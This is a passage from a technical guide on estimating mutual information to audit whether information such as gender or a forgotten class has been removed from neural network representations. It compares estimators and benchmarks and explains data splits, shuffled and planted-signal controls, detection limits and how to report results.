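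MINE and NWJ have no such ceiling, but both contain an average of exp f, which a few high-scoring pairs can dominate. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, proved that with a perfect critic and n re-matched pairs, the variance of the NWJ estimate is at least (e^I − 1)/n, where I is the true mutual information. The variance of MINE grows similarly for large n. With 10,000 re-matched pairs, the standard deviation of NWJ is at least 0.003 nats for a true value of 0.1 nats, 1.5 nats for a true value of 10, and 220 nats for a true value of 20. To reduce the variance, Song and Ermon limit the critic's scores to a fixed range inside the exponential average. In their tests on Gaussian data, this cut the variance by nearly two orders of magnitude with a similar bias, but the result is no longer a guaranteed lower bound.

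McAllester and Stratos explain why more careful sampling cannot solve the problem. Suppose a critic gives its highest score, F, to a kind of pair that makes up 1 in N of the re-matched pairs. A sample of N re-matched pairs will include none of this kind at least a quarter of the time, yet this kind contributes exp(F)/N to the true average. A cautious lower bound must allow for such pairs, so it cannot exceed F − ln(exp(F)/N) = ln N. The paper that introduced MINE claimed that a moderate number of samples guarantees accuracy, but McAllester and Stratos traced this claim to a misapplied inequality.

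They also proved a limit on any estimator that, for every distribution, returns a value no higher than the true mutual information with a probability of at least 99%. Given N samples, with N at least 50, such an estimator will return at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with a probability of at least 96%, however large the true value is. For 100,000 samples, the limit is 28 nats. The proof uses the birthday problem. If a variable has far more than N² rare values, a sample of N will probably contain none of them twice. The sample then looks like one from a variable with only some multiple of N² values, whose entropy is about 2 ln N plus a constant. The limit does not apply to the difference-of-entropies estimator, which does not guarantee a lower bound.

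Song and Ermon also tested whether estimators satisfy basic properties of mutual information when the true value is unknown. An estimate should be zero for independent variables, should not increase when a variable is processed, and should double for two independent copies of the same pair. In their experiments X was an image of a digit or an object, and Y was the top few rows of that image.

| Test | Critic-based estimators | Separate density models for X, Y and the pair |
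|---|---|---|
| No rows shown, so the value should be 0 | Passed | Failed |
| Second copy of the image, with fewer rows shown, should add nothing | InfoNCE and the clipped estimator passed; MINE failed on digits | Failed on object images |
| Second, independent image should double the value | Failed unless very few rows were visible | Almost perfect |

Song and Ermon conclude that density models do badly when the mutual information is small and critics do badly when it is large. This is a reason to prefer critics for removal claims, but passing the tests is little evidence that an estimator is sensitive. An estimator that returned zero for every dataset would pass all three, including the one that requires the estimate to double, because twice zero is zero.

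The ceiling, the variance and the McAllester–Stratos limit hardly matter to an auditor who expects a value below one nat. If the estimate is near zero, the auditor needs to check whether the estimator responds to the signal at all, which requires testing it on data with a known, nonzero amount of dependence.

### A benchmark with known answers

Foresti and colleagues published the broadest set of such data in July 2026. One half of their benchmark starts from distributions whose mutual information has a formula, including correlated Gaussians, variables with heavy tails, and continuous variables rounded to a few levels. To make estimation harder, they passed Gaussian pairs through invertible networks that bend them into rings, crescents or an S-shaped sheet, which leaves the true mutual information unchanged.

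The other half uses real images. Foresti and colleagues choose two labels with known mutual information and replace each label with a random image of that class. As long as an image determines its class, the two images have the same mutual information as the two labels. In a continuous version, they scale the brightness of the two images by numbers with a known dependence. They use 50,000 pairs of MNIST handwritten digits as raw pixels. For CIFAR-10 photographs, they first train a network to compress each image into an embedding of 16 or 512 numbers.

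The comparison covered seven estimators: MINE, NWJ, InfoNCE, KSG, WKL, MINDE-C and MINDE-J. KSG and WKL need no training and use the distances between neighboring samples. MINDE-C and MINDE-J use diffusion models, which learn a distribution by gradually adding noise to the data.

No estimator was best in every setting. On pairs of single numbers with a true value of 2 nats, KSG was essentially exact and took far less compute than any network. With 64 correlated Gaussian coordinates on each side and a true value of 128 nats, InfoNCE gave 6.24, MINE 9.5 and KSG 5.0, while the diffusion estimators gave about 100. With little data, the diffusion estimators overestimated. On four-dimensional Gaussians with a true value of 8 nats, MINDE-C gave 360 nats from 100 samples and 29 from 1,000, and needed roughly 10,000 to come close.

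The invertible maps increased the error considerably even when the true mutual information was low. At a true value of 1 nat, InfoNCE had an error of 0.02 on correlated Gaussians and 0.56 on the S-shaped sheet, while KSG's error rose from 0.01 to 0.26. The estimate can therefore be much lower for a representation that encodes information along a curved surface than for one that encodes the same information along straight lines.

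The image results matter most for removal claims because the true mutual information is small. The table gives the errors for image pairs that share class information, at true values of 0, 0.5 and 2.3.

| Estimator | Raw digits: 0 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 16-number embeddings: 0 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINE | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| NWJ | 0.00 | 0.41 | 1.36 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
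| InfoNCE | too slow | too slow | too slow | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| MINDE-C | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| MINDE-J | unstable | unstable | unstable | 4.06 | 4.10 | 6.50 |
| KSG | too slow | too slow | too slow | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WKL | too slow | too slow | too slow | 0.00 | 0.50 | 2.30 |

The values are in nats, the unit the appendix uses for its tables of estimates. The highest label value, 2.3, also fits this unit, since it is ln 10, the entropy of ten equally common classes. The errors are absolute, so an error of 0.41 at a true value of 0.5 could mean an estimate of 0.09 or 0.91. But in the appendix, the average NWJ estimate is below the true value for every distribution, dimension and sample size that Foresti and colleagues list. The estimate was therefore almost certainly about 0.09 nats, and NWJ missed more than four fifths of the information about which digit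 the images shared. An auditor who saw 0.09 might well report that the two representations were nearly independent.

On raw digits, MINE and NWJ both had an error of 0.00 for independent images, so their errors at 0.5 could not have been predicted from that result. WKL is an extreme case. Its error on the embeddings equals the true value at every level, as it would if the estimator always returned zero. The same happens on rounded Gaussian data from 1 to 10 nats. A comparison on independent data alone would rank WKL above MINDE-C, even though MINDE-C at least detects when images are dependent.

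With embeddings of 16 numbers per image, the critics' errors fell to 0.03 nats or less at every level, and with 512 numbers they stayed at or below 0.05. Foresti and colleagues report that the same estimators failed completely on uncompressed CIFAR-10 images. The good results probably depend on embeddings that make the class easy to read, whereas the designer of an erased representation has tried to make the attribute hard to find. The errors on raw pixels may therefore be a better guide to what can go wrong in an audit, although pixels and erased activations are difficult for different reasons.

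### Compressing before estimating

These results suggest compressing each variable first. A lower bound on the mutual information between the compressed versions is also a lower bound for the originals, by the data processing inequality. But compression can discard the information the variables share. *Approximating mutual information of high-dimensional variables using learned representations* (Gowri, Lun and colleagues, 2024) describes two variables with thousands of independent coordinates each, where only one pair of coordinates, one from each variable, is strongly related. Compressing the variables separately will probably drop that pair, because it accounts for a tiny part of either variable.

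Gowri and colleagues compress the two variables jointly, using one network to encode X and another to encode Y, each into 8 numbers. From each code, further networks reconstruct both X and Y. Reconstructing the other variable forces the code to keep what the two have in common. They train the networks on half of the data and apply KSG to the codes of the other half, so that overfitting cannot create dependence. Training minimizes squared error, so reconstructing the other variable only rewards information that shifts that variable's average. The codes could still lose a dependence that changes only its spread, for example.

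One experiment tested how unrelated coordinates affect the estimators by putting 1 bit of mutual information into a single pair of coordinates and adding independent ones. With up to 10,000 samples, KSG could no longer come within 0.1 bits of the true value once each variable had 13 coordinates. MINE failed at 25 coordinates and above, and InfoNCE at 37 and above. The compression method needed at most 4,000 samples to reach that accuracy at any size up to 50 coordinates. Its advantage disappeared when every coordinate carried part of the dependence.

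Another of Gowri and colleagues' tests closely resembles a removal audit. They took 4,402 protein sequences, each represented by 1,024 numbers from a protein language model, and paired them so that the true mutual information was between 0 and 1 bit. A gender audit has a similar number of dimensions and the same maximum. Across 200 of these datasets, MINE and InfoNCE almost never gave an estimate above zero. KSG's estimates ranked the datasets roughly correctly but were consistently too low, while the compression method's estimates were close to the true values. These results are hard to reconcile with the small errors that Foresti and colleagues found for MINE and InfoNCE on CIFAR-10 embeddings. Those embeddings were trained on the images in question, whereas Gowri and colleagues had far fewer samples and used a general-purpose representation. An auditor's situation will often be closer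 to that of Gowri and colleagues.

Gowri and colleagues used the same default settings for their own method in all of these tests, because they think a useful estimator should not need much tuning. Further tuning might have improved MINE and InfoNCE on the protein data. But tuning requires some sign of success, which an estimator that returns zero doesn't provide.

### Estimators that model densities

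Other estimators model the distributions themselves. Besides the difference-of-entropies estimator, the main kinds use flows, copulas or diffusion.

Flow and copula methods map each variable to a Gaussian with a normalizing flow, then fit a simple model to the remaining dependence. In *Neural Mutual Information Estimation with Vector Copulas*, Chen, Ou and colleagues (2025) convert the flows' output to ranks, so that each variable becomes uniform. The joint distribution of the ranks, called a copula, contains only the dependence between the variables. They fit the copula with a mixture of Gaussian copulas, doubling the number of components until the fit to validation data stops improving. Their estimate of the mutual information is the average log density of the fitted copula.

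If the flows were perfect, this estimate would be a lower bound, since a badly fitted copula can only reduce the average. Imperfect flows leave the ranks slightly non-uniform, and the copula model can fit this non-uniformity as dependence, which raises the estimate. The method can also miss a signal when there are too few samples to justify extra components. The search then stops early, and a single Gaussian copula captures only linear relations between the transformed variables.

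The diffusion estimators add noise to X in small steps. A network learns the direction in which the density of the noisy X rises fastest, once given Y and once without it. The squared difference between the two directions, added up over all noise levels, gives the mutual information. MINDE-C works this way. MINDE-J instead learns the joint distribution of X and Y, and Foresti and colleagues found it much less reliable on images. Because the estimate is a sum of squares, it cannot be negative. When X and Y are independent, the two true directions are the same, so any difference comes from errors in the network. This is consistent with MINDE-C's errors of 0.06 and 0.07 nats on independent images, so an estimate of 0.07 nats from MINDE-C would not be evidence of a leak. Training also stops short of noise-free data, so the estimator misses dependence in details finer than the smallest noise level.

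### Which estimator to use

For a removal claim, a valid lower bound is more useful than a close estimate with no guarantee, because a lower bound clearly above zero refutes the claim. An estimate near zero needs the same further checks with every estimator. The table below summarizes the evidence above, but its limits on dimension and sample size are rough, and an auditor should test them on data similar to their own. "Yes" means that the estimator's expected value on held-out data is at most the true mutual information, though a single estimate can still exceed it by chance.

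| Target | Dimension and sample size | Reasonable choice | Lower bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Representation of any size, with enough examples of each class | Classifier: H(Y) minus held-out loss | Yes |
| Single number | Representation of any size | Predictor of the target after mapping its ranks to a Gaussian | Yes |
| Short vector | Up to about 10 numbers on each side, 1,000 samples or more | KSG | No |
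| Vector | Tens of numbers on each side, 10,000 samples or more | InfoNCE or NWJ | Yes |
| Vector | As in the previous row | MINE | Only with the constant a fixed beforehand |
| Long vector | Hundreds or thousands of numbers, a few thousand samples | Joint compression, then KSG | No |
| Long vector | Hundreds or thousands of numbers, 10,000 samples or more | Joint compression on separate data, then InfoNCE | Yes |
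| Vector of any length | Enough samples to fill each cluster | Classifier of the target's cluster index | Yes |
| Vector with strong dependence, above about 10 nats | 10,000 samples or more | Diffusion, copula or difference of entropies | No |

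## Running the estimate: data splits, controls and uncertainty

The procedure is the same for every estimator. The auditor fixes the variables and the population, splits the data, trains and selects a predictor, and scores it once on test data. The auditor then repeats the run with other random seeds, runs two controls, and reports an interval and a detection limit. An artificial example shows what each step contributes, because we can calculate its true mutual information.

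### A label hidden in a product

Let the label S be a fair coin with values −1 and 1, and let A be another such coin, which the auditor never sees. The representation has two coordinates, Z₁ and Z₂. Z₁ equals A and Z₂ equals the product A·S, except that noise flips the sign of each coordinate with probability 0.1.

Neither coordinate alone is related to S. Z₁ depends only on A, and Z₂ is equally likely to be −1 or 1 whatever S is, because A is a fair coin. However, A cancels out in the product Z₁Z₂, which equals S unless the noise flipped exactly one coordinate. This happens with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The remaining uncertainty about S is the entropy of an 82/18 coin, 0.680 bits, so the mutual information is 1 − 0.680 = 0.320 bits.

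A logistic predictor multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. Here its best weights are zero, so it always outputs 50%. Its score, the target's entropy minus the cross-entropy, is 0 bits. The same kind of predictor learns to output 82% and scores 0.320 bits if the auditor gives it the product as input.

### Fixing the question and splitting the data

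Before training anything, the auditor should write down which layer and token position the representation comes from, how the label was assigned, and which texts the claim covers. The population matters because an estimate that is correct for the people in a dataset may not hold for anyone else. Suppose a dataset contains ten biographies of each person, and the auditor splits the texts at random. Nearly everyone in the test set then also appears in the training set, so a predictor can learn to recognize people and recall their gender. It may score close to 1 bit even if the representation reveals nothing about the gender of a new person.

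If a claim is about new people, all the texts about one person must go into the same part of the data. The same applies to sentences from one document or frames from one video. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a study of tests used in interpretability research, splits a text corpus into contiguous blocks so that each part contains different articles.

Repeated units also reduce the effective sample size. If 2,000 test texts describe 200 people, with ten texts per person, and all ten give the same score, the test set contains only 200 independent scores. The auditor should average the scores for each person and calculate the uncertainty from the 200 averages.

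The auditor splits the data into training, validation and test sets. The auditor fits the predictor's weights on the training set and makes every other choice on the validation set, including the architecture, the length of training and any correction of the probabilities. The auditor then uses the test set once, to compute the final score. A common split is 70%, 15% and 15%, but an auditor who expects a value near zero may want a larger test set, because its size determines how precise the score is.

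Validation loss is a sound basis for choosing between predictors as long as they predict the same target from the same representation. The target's entropy and the mutual information are then constant, so the predictor with the lowest expected loss also has the smallest gap between its estimate and the true mutual information. For this reason, *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) recommends using whichever predictor performs best on the task, even if it is large and complex.

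### Which way each error pushes the estimate

The table lists the main sources of error, with sizes for the two-sign example or for similarly simple cases.

| Source of error | Effect on the estimate | Example in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring on the training data | Too high | 100 weights fitted to 5,000 cases without any information: about +0.014 |
| Imperfect predictor, scored on held-out data | Too low | Logistic predictor: 0 when the true value is 0.320 |
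| Overconfident probabilities | Too low, sometimes negative | 99% certainty with 82% accuracy: −0.21 when the true value is 0.320 |
| Choosing the best of 20 predictors on the test set | Too high | True scores of 0, independent standard errors of 0.002: about +0.004 |
| Replacing negative values with zero before averaging | Too high | True score of 0, standard error of 0.01: about +0.004 |
| Wrong target entropy | Either way | 60/40 label treated as balanced: +0.029; the reverse: −0.029 |

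Training scores are too high because the predictor also fits chance patterns. In large samples, each unnecessary weight raises the total training log-likelihood by about half a nat and lowers the total on a fresh sample of the same size by a similar amount. With 100 weights and 5,000 training cases, each effect is about 0.01 nats, or 0.014 bits, per case. A slightly negative held-out score is therefore normal when a representation contains no information, but overfitting can also hide a small amount of information.

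Overconfidence can lower the estimate far more. In the table's example, each confident error adds 6.6 bits to the total log loss. Temperature scaling usually fixes this by dividing the predictor's log-odds by one constant, chosen on the validation set. Here a constant of about 3 lowers the predictor's confidence from 99% to 82% and restores the estimate to the full 0.320 bits without changing any of its guesses.

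In *Cosine Misleads*, Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) trained five variants of a model that answers questions about images, and predicted the correct answer letter, A to D, from 2,048 activations. For one variant, the predictor was right on 66% of 191 questions, although the most common letter was correct for only 37%. Its cross-entropy was 1.307 nats and the label's entropy was 1.267, so the bound was −0.040 nats, which they reported as zero.

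The information was clearly there, because the loss falls to 1.015 nats and the bound rises to 0.25 nats if we keep the predictor's guesses but assign 66% probability to the guessed letter and divide the rest equally among the other three. Zhang and colleagues attribute the high loss to uncertain predictions, but overconfidence is at least as likely, since each fit used only about 150 questions. Two other variants had losses above 1.9 nats, worse than the 1.386 nats from giving every letter 25%.

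The five unclipped bounds in these results average −0.23 nats, but clipping the three negative ones to zero raises the average to 0.05. Clipping a single final bound is harmless because mutual information is never negative, but averages and comparisons should use the raw values. Zhang and colleagues also note that clipping erased the order of the three variants.

They did use the observed entropy of the labels. If they had assumed four equally common letters, every bound would have risen by 0.119 nats, enough to make the −0.040 positive. In *Information Leakage Detection through Approximate Bayes-optimal Prediction*, Gupta, Wever and Hüllermeier (2024) replace the entropy with the loss of the best constant predictor, which uses only the class frequencies. They subtract the trained predictor's loss from it to estimate how much a computer system reveals about a secret. An auditor can do the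 same by fitting the constant predictor on the training labels and scoring both predictors on the same test cases. The constant predictor's loss can still be slightly above the true entropy, which raises the estimate, so estimating the class frequencies also requires enough data.

### The interval and its limits

The score is the mean, over test cases, of the log probability that the trained predictor gave to the true label minus the log probability that the constant predictor gave to it. Its standard error is the standard deviation of these differences divided by the square root of the number of independent cases.

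In the two-sign example, the predictor that receives the product gains 0.714 bits on each case it gets right and loses 1.474 bits on each case it gets wrong. The mean is 0.320 bits per case, with a standard deviation of 0.84 bits. With 2,000 test cases, the standard error is 0.019 bits, and a 95% interval around a score of 0.320 runs from 0.283 to 0.357.

Detecting a weak signal takes much more data. If noise flips each coordinate with probability 0.4, the product agrees with S only 52% of the time, and the mutual information is about 0.0012 bits. With 2,000 cases, the interval extends 0.0025 bits to each side, more than twice the true value. Reducing this half-width to the size of the signal takes about 9,600 cases. Even then, the interval excludes zero only about half the time, and raising that to 80% takes about 19,600 cases.

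This calculation assumes that no rare case dominates the average. A predictor that outputs probabilities like 0.000001 can score well on 2,000 cases and then lose 20 bits on the next one. Limiting its probabilities to a range such as 1% to 99% before the final test prevents this.

The interval describes the expected score of one trained predictor, so its upper end is not an upper limit on mutual information. If an auditor trains the logistic predictor on 5,000 cases of the two-sign example, with flips back at 0.1, and tests it on 2,000, a typical 95% interval runs from about −0.002 to 0.001 bits. The true mutual information is 0.320 bits. More test data would only narrow the interval around the predictor's near-zero expected score. If the lower end is above zero, however, the representation very probably contains information about the label.

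The interval also leaves out variation between training runs. A small neural network trained on Z₁ and Z₂ might learn the product with some random seeds and not with others. Suppose three of five seeds score about 0.32 bits and two score 0. Their average of 0.19 is still a valid lower bound on the mutual information, but none of the five networks scored close to it. It is better to choose a seed by validation loss, test that network, and report the spread of validation scores across seeds. That spread cannot replace the standard error across cases, because the five networks are scored on the same 2,000 cases and not on 10,000 independent ones.

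Auditors often test many layers or attributes at once, and some estimates will then exceed an ordinary significance threshold by chance. Gupta and colleagues use the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. This protects against false reports of a leak but makes real leaks harder to detect. An auditor who wants to show that information is gone should therefore apply the same correction when measuring the detection limit.

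### The shuffled control

For the shuffled control, the auditor pairs representations with labels at random, so the true mutual information is zero, and then repeats the whole procedure, including training, selection and calibration. Shuffling only the test labels would not reveal overfitting or a leak between the splits.

Shuffling must keep each independent unit intact. *Refit the Probe* (2026), which predicts the state of a computation from a network's activations, swaps whole label sequences between inputs rather than shuffling individual labels. With ten shuffles for each of three model seeds, average control accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2% on a task with a 50% baseline, while predictors using the real labels were almost perfect.

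Shuffled runs also provide a significance test. If k of M shuffled runs score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (k + 1)/(M + 1). The smallest possible p-value is therefore 0.05 with 19 shuffles and 0.01 with 99. A shuffled score clearly above zero points to a mistake in the procedure, such as duplicates across the splits or a wrong entropy value.

Shuffling all the labels sometimes removes associations that the control should preserve. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports predictors of whether inserting a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning leads to success. Inserting states from early in the reasoning succeeds more often, so a predictor could do well just by recognizing a state's position. One control therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position, and all 50 real predictors in the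 main analysis outperform it. In a gender audit, shuffling within each profession would similarly test whether a representation contains information about gender beyond what profession reveals. An auditor testing the broader claim that no gender information remains needs the full shuffle, because information that comes through profession also counts against that claim.

Interpretability papers often use a different control with a similar name. The control task, introduced in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), gives each distinct word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. For example, *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) assigns each vocabulary word a random part of speech. A predictor that does well on the control task can evidently memorize words, so researchers subtract its accuracy on that task from its accuracy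 on the real task and call the difference selectivity.

The 2019 paper argues that only the predictor can learn such a task. But a representation that identifies the word also determines its random label, so the mutual information may be as large as the label's entropy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) confirms that the representation matters, since accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when a randomly initialized language model replaced the trained one. A control task is thus useful for studying memorization, but it can't show what an estimator returns when the mutual information is zero. Subtracting a control-task score from a mutual information estimate could also make a real leak look like zero.

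### The planted-signal control

In the two-sign example, the logistic predictor passes the shuffled control by correctly scoring about zero on shuffled data. But it also scores about zero on the real data, where it misses 0.320 bits. Only a test on data that contain information can reveal this failure.

A simple way to plant a known amount is to leave the representation alone and make up a new label. The auditor chooses a two-valued function g of the representation, calculates it for every case, and flips the result with probability ε. Once the representation is known, the flips are the only uncertainty left. The mutual information between the representation and the new label T is therefore exactly

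I(Z; T) = H(T) − h(ε),

where h(ε) is the entropy of a coin with probabilities ε and 1 − ε. This works however complicated the distribution of the activations is. The function g might be the sign of one coordinate, the side of a plane on which the activations fall, or the product of two signs.

The next table shows the best expected scores for three planted labels in the two-sign representation, in bits.

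| Planted label | True value | Logistic predictor on Z₁ and Z₂ | Predictor given only the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z₁, flipped with probability 0.1 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0 |
| Z₁Z₂, flipped with probability 0.1 | 0.531 | 0 | 0.531 |
| Z₁Z₂, never flipped | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The second and third labels show that the logistic predictor misses even a full bit when the information is in the product. An auditor who planted only the first label would miss this failure and conclude that the predictor works perfectly. The planted signals should therefore include nonlinear ones and signals in directions where the activations vary little.

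To find the detection limit, the auditor raises ε until the procedure no longer reports the signal reliably, for example until the 95% interval lies above zero in fewer than 90% of runs. By that standard, with 2,000 test cases and a well-trained predictor, the limit for a signal in Z₁ is about 0.015 bits, which corresponds to flipping the label with probability 0.43. The limit rises to about 0.028 bits if the auditor tests 24 layers and the signal has to pass the strictest Holm–Bonferroni threshold. The logistic predictor cannot detect a signal in the product at any strength, so it has no detection limit for that signal.

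Laboratory chemists use a similar quantity, the limit of detection. *Metric Hub* (2026), a collection of quality measures for medical data, defines it as the average reading of blank samples plus a multiple, typically 3, of the standard deviation of readings from a low-concentration sample. Shuffled runs can serve as the blanks and weak planted signals as the low-concentration samples. In our example, a planted signal of 0.013 bits has a standard error of 0.0043 bits, so this rule gives a limit of 0.013 bits, close to the figure above. The auditor should state the limit as the true amount planted, since an imperfect predictor's score may be much lower.

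Published planted-signal tests show how insensitive a procedure can be. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) reports a negative result from 148 saved states of networks in training. To check it, the researchers added a known signal to their measurements. The test detected this signal reliably only once it reached 0.710 on their scale, 7.7 times the 0.092 observed in the real data. The negative result therefore excludes only strong signals of the kind they added, as the paper states.

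The control can also reveal that a measurement doesn't work at a particular layer or position. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured how strongly directions linked to moral content in a language model's activations project onto the space spanned by other such directions. These projections should be large, but at the position just before the model's answer they were 0.40 to 0.47, below the 95th percentile for random directions (0.557). A low reading for any other direction at that position would therefore not have been evidence of absence. This failure was found in one model, but checking sensitivity at each layer and position is worth the effort to avoid a false claim of removal.

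Planted signals can themselves be faulty. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* removed directions that should have helped predict particular concepts, and measured how often its test detected the removal. The detection rates in four combinations of model and layer were 100%, 79%, 55% and 7%. In the 7% case, 93% of the removals had the opposite of their intended effect, so the low rate is little evidence about the test's sensitivity. A made-up label avoids this problem because its information content can be calculated from its formula.

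A test can pass a control with a strong signal and still have too little data to detect a plausible effect. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026) describes a study of physiological responses in which the positive controls passed and the main result was a clear null. The researchers calculated only afterwards that 30 trials per person could not have revealed any plausible effect. They recommend basing such calculations on the variation in the actual measurements, since the required sample size can otherwise be wrong by a factor of ten.

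### How the choice of classifier affects the result

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, in effect ran a large planted-signal test. They wanted to measure how much a model's learned concepts reveal about the final answer beyond what the true concepts reveal. In symbols, this leakage is

I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C),

where Y is the answer, C the true concepts and Ĉ the learned ones. They estimated each entropy with a separate classifier, so the result, like a difference-of-entropies estimate, is not a lower bound.

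They generated artificial data with 30 levels of leakage and between 500 and 10,000 cases, corrected the classifiers' probabilities with temperature scaling, and averaged five runs for each setting. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees in sequence, was the most stable of the three classifiers, and its estimates fell consistently as the planted leakage fell. A neural network with one hidden layer did reasonably well when there was little noise, but its estimates became erratic and sometimes negative in harder settings. Random forests, which average many independently trained trees, often gave negative estimates, and their values were generally small and hardly changed with the amount of leakage.

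An auditor who used only random forests could have reported almost no leakage at every level. XGBoost may still not be the right choice everywhere, because Makonnen and colleagues mostly used default settings and checked whether the estimates followed the expected trend, not whether they matched a known number of bits. The result is a good reason to try several kinds of classifier, choose among them on validation data, and test the chosen one with planted signals.

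### Reliability checks for critic-based estimates

When the target is another vector, the estimate may also depend strongly on the sample size and the critic's architecture. In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman propose checks for both. Their critic converts each variable into a short list of numbers and scores a pair by the dot product of the two lists. They lengthen the lists until the estimate stops rising.

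They then divide the data into γ equal parts, for γ from 1 to 10, and make a separate estimate on each part. A plot of the average estimate against γ shows how the result depends on sample size. If the plot is nearly straight, they extend the line to γ = 0, which corresponds to unlimited data. To test for straightness, they fit a quadratic curve and divide the absolute value of its quadratic coefficient by that of its linear coefficient. If the ratio exceeds 0.1, they drop the largest γ and repeat the test. If only values up to 5 remain, the procedure returns "estimation unreliable" instead of a number. They also check that the points don't lie systematically on one side of the line.

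They use an unusual stopping rule, tracking the estimate on held-out data and reporting the training-set estimate from the epoch where the held-out estimate peaks. They argue that held-out estimates are too low on average, and that stopping at the peak keeps the training estimate from growing too large. The reported value may well be closer to the true one, but it is no longer a held-out lower bound. An auditor who uses the method should also report the held-out value, and run the shuffled control to check that the training value stays near zero.

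On artificial data with 500 dimensions per variable, only 10 hidden dimensions and a true value of 4 bits, the method gave 4.1 ± 0.2 bits from 256 samples and 3.7 ± 0.1 from 16,384. On pairs of distorted handwritten digits that share only their class, it gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits, where the true value is about 3.3. The joint compression method of Gowri and colleagues, which did best on protein data in the previous section, gave only 1.6 bits on the artificial data with 16,384 samples. A planted-signal control is therefore needed even when an estimator has done well on other data.

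The checks can also pass when the estimate is wrong. One problem in a standard set of 40, a three-dimensional spiral, has a true mutual information of 1.02 nats. A small critic gave 0.69 ± 0.04 and passed both numerical checks, while a larger critic gave 0.99 ± 0.05. The error bar on the first result measured how stable the small critic was and did not account for the information it missed.

Values near zero are especially hard to check this way. When Abdelaleem and colleagues spread 4 bits over 500 hidden dimensions, each dimension carried only 0.008 bits, and about 100,000 samples were not enough for a reliable estimate. If every part of the data is too small to show the signal, all the estimates are close to zero and lie on a nearly straight line, so the plot doesn't show the curvature they expect from such failures. Another estimator, tested with 256 samples, similarly passed their curvature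 test with 1.14 ± 0.15 bits when the true value was 4, which is why they added the check on the points around the line. For weak signals, their analysis of a Gaussian model implies that the number of samples needed is proportional to the square of the number of hidden dimensions and inversely proportional to the mutual information. Detecting 0.01 bits thus takes about ten times as many samples as detecting 0.1 bits in the same number of dimensions.

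### Reporting the result

A reader needs to know what the auditor measured, how precisely, and what the procedure could have found. For the logistic predictor in the two-sign example, a complete report might read as follows:

> We predicted S from Z₁ and Z₂ with logistic regression, using 5,000 independent training cases and a separate validation set. On 2,000 test cases the score was −0.0004 bits (95% interval −0.002 to 0.001). Scores on shuffled data were similar. The procedure detected planted signals as small as 0.015 bits in a single coordinate in 90% of runs, but it did not detect a planted signal of 1 bit in the product of the two coordinates.

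Without the last two sentences, this would look like strong evidence that the representation contains no information about S, and a reader would not know to try a predictor that can use the product. Such a predictor would find the missing 0.320 bits.

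## Why a predictor can miss information that is present

A predictor's gap, CE(q) − H(Y | X), is the sum of three parts, each with a different cause. To define them, let q* be the best predictor in the predictive family, the set of predictors the auditor allows. Let q_N be the member of the family with the lowest loss on the N training cases.

| Part of the gap | When it is large |
|---|---|
| CE(q*) minus the true conditional entropy | No predictor in the family is good |
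| CE(q_N) minus CE(q*) | The sample is too small to identify a good predictor |
| CE(q) minus CE(q_N) | Training does not reach the best fit |

Stopping training early can make the last part negative, because a network that has not fully fitted its training data often does better on new cases. An auditor cannot measure any of the parts directly, but each cause has different observable signs.

### A family that is too narrow

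The logistic predictor in the two-sign example missed 0.320 bits because no logistic predictor on those two coordinates can beat guessing. The same happens whenever the representation has the same average for both values of the attribute, because the covariance between representation and attribute is then zero. The gradient of the logistic loss at zero weights is proportional to that covariance, so it is also zero. Since the loss is convex, zero weights are optimal.

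For example, suppose a coordinate is −1 or 1 for texts about women and −3 or 3 for texts about men, and all four values are equally likely. The coordinate determines the label completely, but its average is zero for both groups, so a logistic predictor scores 0 bits. If the auditor adds the square of the coordinate as a second input, the same kind of predictor can reach the full 1 bit. Other families of predictors miss other patterns. A decision tree of depth two uses at most two coordinates for any case, so it scores 0 bits if the label is the product of three coordinates that are independent random signs.

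When the predictor family is too narrow to capture the information, training loss and held-out loss both stay close to the target's entropy, however much data the auditor adds. A richer family then lowers both losses. But if a richer family does no better, the narrow one may still have been inadequate.

In *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers after various attempts to make them forget one class, on six image datasets and one text dataset. They compared how well a logistic predictor and a network with one hidden layer of 128 units could tell from a model's internal features whether an example belonged to the forgotten class. Guessing would give about 50% accuracy. The table shows the predictors' accuracy in percent on photographs (CIFAR-10), chest X-rays (COVID-19) and object shapes (ModelNet).

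| Model | CIFAR-10: logistic | network | COVID-19: logistic | network | ModelNet: logistic | network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained from scratch without the class | 83.3 | 86.7 | 78.0 | 80.8 | 71.6 | 65.1 |
| Fine-tuned on the other classes | 90.2 | 93.5 | 96.2 | 96.2 | 77.1 | 77.1 |
| Boundary Unlearning, which shifts the decision boundary | 88.1 | 87.1 | 94.6 | 92.6 | 79.2 | 76.0 |
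| A few-shot unlearning method | 79.4 | 74.3 | 67.4 | 66.7 | 50.9 | 49.9 |

Across all seven datasets, the network did better in 8 of the 28 comparisons, equally well in 2 and worse in 18. Yu and colleagues infer that the information left by Boundary Unlearning is mainly linear, and that the few-shot method, which ruined most of the image classifiers, left no meaningful nonlinear structure.

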